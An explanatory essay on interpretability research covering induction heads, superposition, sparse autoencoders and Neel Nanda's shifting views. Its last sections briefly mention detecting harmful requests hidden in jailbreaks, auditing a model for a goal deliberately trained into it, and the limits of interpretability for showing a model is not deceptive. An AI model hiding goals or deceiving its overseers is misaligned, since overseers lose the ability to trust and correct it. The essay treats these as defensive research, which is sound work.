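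This advice is sensible for someone who wants to know what induction heads are and why people found them exciting. It's less good for someone deciding whether to believe the paper, since a reader who follows it will see the correlations and the best anecdotes but may miss Argument 3, which contains the experiments that the authors consider their strongest evidence.

Nanda also thinks one of the paper's best-known results, that induction heads form at about the same time in all models, is somewhat overblown. His preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depends a good deal on the learning rate (how large a step training takes at each update) and on how the model encodes position. He still finds it fascinating that the timing doesn't depend on model size. The paper isn't entirely consistent about the timing, putting the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main argument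 but at 1 to 3 billion for small models in the technical details.

The 2024 guide repeats the advice and the doubt, but Nanda moved the paper to a "Bonus" section. He thinks that nothing important in the field has properly built on the paper, and that the framework paper already contained the essential idea.

### Which heads learn a task from examples?

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". The model can't get this answer by copying, because "Cairo" isn't in the prompt.

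Olsson and colleagues knew about the two meanings and chose the loss measure because it didn't depend on particular tasks. But they also found that, after the sudden change, it gave about the same score for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models are far better at few-shot tasks, so the score probably measures something other than few-shot ability.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact encoding of a task, such as "give the capital", and adding it to a model's activations can make the model do the task without examples. To find the heads that carry these vectors, Yin and Steinhardt scrambled the answers in a prompt and checked which heads' normal output helped the model recover.

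Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap, but heads that score high as one type tend to score fairly high as the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the top induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy badly, while removing induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads. On the loss measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew.

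This explains much of the conflict with the 2022 paper. Induction heads contribute to the quantity that paper measured, but in larger models that contribution is a poor guide to few-shot learning. In the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so extrapolating from small models, as Argument 6 does, was riskier than it looked.

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function vector heads begin training as induction heads and later change, while none changed in the opposite direction. They speculated that induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. Şahin and colleagues tested a closely related idea by training two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but giving one of them no training signal for tokens it could have copied from an earlier matching pair.

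The second model was bad at copying, with accuracy on repeated random tokens 66% lower than the normal model's, and it never went through the sudden change. But on 34 tasks that call for an answer of the "Cairo" kind, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, it outperformed the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. Part of the normal model's few-shot score apparently came from copying answers out of the prompt.

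So a model doesn't need the sudden change to learn few-shot tasks. It's less clear whether it could learn them with no induction heads at all, since the second model still developed some, though fewer and weaker. The main comparison also uses one training run of each kind.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Even simple copying involves more than one kind of head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", a token head attends to the next token to be copied, "window", while a concept head attends to the word's last token, "ane", where the model represents the whole word.

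To find concept heads, the researchers took a head's output just before a word of several tokens and inserted it into an unrelated prompt. If this made the word's second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word. They then removed token heads and concept heads separately from four models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without token heads, the models failed to copy nonsense but could still translate, while without concept heads they got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Either kind was enough for copying ordinary English words. The split was less clear in one model, Pythia.

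With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy, and Llama 3 rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which a person may read "canary" aloud as "parrot". They also took the concept heads' output while a model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and inserted it into a prompt for translating Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

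These results help explain the translation head in the 2022 paper. It scored 0.85 for attending to the right place on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying them, which is less surprising if the head mainly carries meanings instead of just copying tokens. The results also support a guess Nanda made on AXRP when Filan asked why models have so many induction heads. He suggested that the heads perform subtly different versions of the same search, some on exact tokens and some on more abstract features.

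Work from 2026 gives induction heads a narrower but still substantial role compared with what Olsson and colleagues proposed. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing induction heads damages a model's ability to recall a list in order more than removing random heads does. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. In all three, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot tasks. The two unusual designs relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one, so the balance between the two kinds of head seems to depend partly on how the model is built. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still uses the two-head circuit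 to explain small attention-only models but describes the mechanism in larger ones as more complex.

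## Superposition: storing more features than there are dimensions

MLP layers are harder to interpret than the attention-head circuits in the last two sections, largely because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda imagined a neuron that activates for Eliezer Yudkowsky, Barack Obama and list variables in Python code. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network with more features than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. They couldn't check this directly in a language model because nobody has a list of the features such a model uses, so they trained tiny networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

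### Features, neurons and interference

Features are properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", but *Toy Models of Superposition* acknowledges that it has no fully satisfactory definition. Counting any function of the input as a feature would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude any chemical pattern that a protein-folding model found before chemists did. The paper loosely defines features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

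*Toy Models of Superposition* treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In a layer where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, each coordinate is a neuron, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. A feature's sparsity is the probability that it is absent, so a feature with a sparsity of 0.99 is active on 1% of inputs.

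A space with 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can represent far more features if they interfere with one another slightly. For example, if two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1, one feature at full strength looks like the other at a tenth of full strength.

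### Two features in one dimension

The toy model compresses a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, into $m$ numbers and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ is a list of constants that the network learns. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance $I_i$:

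$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Suppose there are two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network can store the two in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$ and $b = 0$:

$$x'_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x'_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

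If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, the outputs are correct at 0.8 and 0, because ReLU removes the interference of −0.8 on the second output. If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are off by 0.3, the smaller of the two feature values. Both features are active with probability $p^2$, and the square of the smaller value then averages 1/6, so the expected loss over the two outputs is $2 \times p^2/6 = p^2/3$.

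The network could instead store the first feature perfectly and always output the second one's mean, $p/2$. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$.

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss, storing both | Loss, storing one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0308 |
| 0.57 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Superposition works much better than ignoring the second feature when features are rare, and worse when they are always active. The two strategies break even when each feature is active with probability $p = 4/7$. If the second feature matters only a tenth as much as the first, the break-even point falls to 0.16.

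At the break-even point, the best solution jumps from one arrangement to the other. Elhage and colleagues found such jumps in practice when they varied sparsity and importance, training ten networks at each setting. The boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension were sharp and resembled the ones the team had calculated.

On The Inside View, Nanda explained why rarity makes interference cheap. The chance that both features are active is $p^2$, while the chance that exactly one is active is $2p - 2p^2$. At $p = 0.01$, these are 0.01% and about 2%, so the damaging case almost never occurs. (He gave the second formula as $2p - p^2$, which is the chance that at least one is active, but the argument survives the slip.)

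The network also needs ReLU, because without it interference would add to the network's error even when only one feature was active, and superposition would never help. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the difference for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

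### Pentagons and tetrahedra

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the outcome again depends on sparsity. When the features are always active, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

The authors then gave a network 30 dimensions and 400 equally important, equally rare features. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

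$$D_i = \frac{W_i \cdot W_i}{\sum_j (u_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $u_i$ has length 1 and points the same way as $W_i$, the vector that stores feature $i$. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2. A tetrahedron packs four features into three dimensions. Each feature has a dot product of −1/3 with the other three, so

$$D = \frac{1}{1 + 3 \times \frac{1}{9}} = \frac{3}{4}$$

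The features in the trained networks clustered at such fractions, including 2/3 for triangles, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which hold eight features in three dimensions. Nanda described a network that divides its five dimensions between a triangle and a tetrahedron to store seven features. All the interference within a triangle or tetrahedron is negative, so ReLU removes it whenever only one feature is active. In a pentagon, neighbouring features interfere positively, and the network learns a slightly negative $b$ to remove this interference.

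Real features are rarely independent. For example, fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in pictures. When features occurred together, the toy networks tended to store them at right angles to each other. If there wasn't room, they placed them side by side, and with even less room, they merged them into one direction and lost the difference between them. If features never occurred together, the networks tended to store them in opposite directions, where they would cancel only if both were active.

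Toy Models of Superposition also reports that the loss dropped suddenly when features jumped from one fraction of a dimension to another during training. Networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) as superposition formed. Another experiment trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features exactly. When the features were sparse enough, the networks computed useful approximations for more features than they had neurons.

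Later theory suggests that features that are statistically alike don't always share space equally. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks nearly drop some of these features, while wide networks give every feature a substantial direction.

### Which parts of the paper to read

The walkthrough with Jess Smith mostly covers intuitions and takeaways, so a viewer who wants every experiment will need the paper. In his 2024 guide, Nanda recommends closely reading the paper's first two sections and its discussion of strategy, and closely studying how superposition responds to importance, sparsity and correlation. He thinks people can mostly skim the rest. He calls the geometry, abrupt transitions and learning dynamics "a bit of a nerd snipe" that doesn't obviously carry over to real models.

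Nanda's main criticism of "Toy Models of Superposition" is that it covers only toy models, though he concedes that the title makes this clear. On The Inside View, he was willing to bet that most of the geometry doesn't occur in real models, and called it "too cute by half", but he expected the effect of sparsity to generalise. He also admitted that he would have wrongly predicted that the project would fail because it was so far removed from real models.

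Elhage and colleagues largely agree with him. They thought superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons would probably generalise, but were much less sure about the geometry and learning dynamics. They described some geometric results as almost too elegant to be true.

### Evidence from language models

Nanda distinguishes two kinds of superposition. A model may compress features it already has, as when it represents about 50,000 tokens in a residual stream of roughly a thousand dimensions. It may also compute new features with fewer neurons than features, which is closer to the absolute-value experiment.

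His example of the second kind comes from "Finding Neurons in a Haystack", a 2023 paper led by Wes Gurnee, whom Nanda was mentoring. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect a property from as few neurons as possible. One neuron was often enough for French text. But the model seemed to detect phrases such as "social security" with many polysemantic neurons, each of which also responded to other phrases. Such phrases are ideal for superposition because a token can't complete "social security" and "blood pressure" at the same time, so those two features are never active together.

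Nanda acknowledges that a classifier that can use every neuron will detect "social security" even if the model has no feature for the phrase, because it can add "the current token is *security*" to "the previous token is *social*". Limiting the number of neurons the classifier can use reduces this problem. Nanda says the paper should also have tested whether real phrases are easier to detect than random pairs of words.

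In "Fact Finding", Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how MLP layers store facts. They ruled out some simple explanations but failed to find a complete one. The facts far outnumbered the neurons and did not correspond to individual neurons, which Nanda counts as further evidence of superposition.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, relate superposition to scaling laws, the regular patterns by which larger models achieve lower loss. They modified Anthropic's toy model so they could control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss depended on how many features the network had to leave out, so the way it fell as the model grew varied with how common the different features were. With strong superposition, the network stored every feature and the loss came from interference. The average squared overlap between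 many directions packed into $m$ dimensions is about $1/m$, so the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

They compared this prediction with four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depended on size fell with width $m$ as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Doubling the width would cut that part by about 47%, compared with 50% in the toy model.

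The match is striking, but it supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and examined only the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can't fit into a few thousand dimensions without overlap, so this result is weak evidence about abstract features in the middle of a model. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. The researchers acknowledge that part of the loss must come from processing in the layers, and get an overall exponent near 1 by assuming this part shrinks at a similar rate. They expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters.

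Researchers also disagree about whether interference is always harmful. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models place related features at meaningful angles to share information between them, instead of pushing all features as far apart as possible. Its evidence comes from a fairly small set of features for which the researchers had human ratings. If this is right, the toy model, which treats features as independent, leaves out relationships between features that language models use.

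### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues suggested two main ways to deal with superposition, which researchers could combine. One was to train models without it, which would probably make them perform worse. The other was to leave the model alone and work out its feature directions afterwards, a problem that mathematicians call dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper that Anthropic first released in 2024 about its model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy models with triggering work on the second approach.

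The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It reverses the toy model's compression by expanding a model's activations $a$ into a much longer list $f$ and then reconstructing them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad a' = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

In the basic version, training minimises $\lVert a - a' \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The second term penalises active entries of $f$, so most are zero on any given input. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a candidate feature direction. Researchers read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and guess what it represents.

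Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find three separate features for Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a one-layer model. One responded specifically to Base64 that encoded ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model mention the bridge in almost every answer. This showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour, though Nanda points out that it didn't show that sparse autoencoders are the best way to steer a model.

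*Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that such studies are direct evidence of superposition, since they find more feature directions than dimensions. That conclusion seems premature, because the researcher chooses how many directions the autoencoder has, and a large number doesn't prove that the model uses them all. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

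Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model uses superposition. For example, if two features lie along the diagonals between two neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both features, but the features are at right angles and don't interfere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Superposition is very likely in the token vectors and well supported for word combinations, but nobody has measured how much of it there is in a whole model.

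### Nanda's change of view

In his 2024 guide, Nanda called sparse autoencoders one of the most promising tools in the field. In March 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority. Later that year, he told 80,000 Hours that they were "a fairly useful tool" but had received too much of the field's attention. He said he had worded the announcement a little provocatively to encourage a shift, and that some people had wrongly thought he meant the tools were useless.

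One of his reasons is that sparsity is only a proxy for what researchers want. Suppose a model represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". On the word "elephant", both features should be active, but an autoencoder can use one entry instead of two by including "starts with E" in its elephant direction. It may then learn a direction for "starts with E, except elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption, and newer designs reduce it. Autoencoders also miss concepts, even though the largest Nanda had seen had between 12 and 16 million entries. They also require a lot of storage and computing power. His team's public set for the Gemma 2 models took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3.

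The test that mattered most to Nanda was practical. His team wanted to detect harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, did much better than sparse autoencoders. The team had expected the autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks because their features were supposed to be meaningful.

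Sparse autoencoders did well when researchers didn't know what to look for. In an exercise at Anthropic, teams tried to discover a goal that researchers had trained into a model, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won. Another group used sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses about why people click on some news headlines more than others, and got better hypotheses than existing methods produced, with less compute.

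Nanda's doubts extend beyond this one tool. The strategy discussion in "Toy Models of Superposition" describes the hope of listing all of a model's features, which would help researchers show that certain harmful circuits don't exist. In 2024, Nanda still told newcomers to read that discussion closely. By 2025, he thought that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" and that researchers would only ever get noisy, partial versions of the list. He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he doesn't expect any other method to either.

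Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he once saw a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal, but had come to see a high chance that it would be a medium one. He now prefers to test methods on concrete tasks, starting with the simplest. He thinks it is reasonable for others to keep pursuing full reverse engineering, partly because sparse autoencoders came out of that pursuit.

Nanda's case for probes depends on good labels. If 30% of the examples that researchers labelled as deception were actually honest mistakes, a probe would learn the wrong concept, and he thinks a sparse autoencoder might reveal the error.
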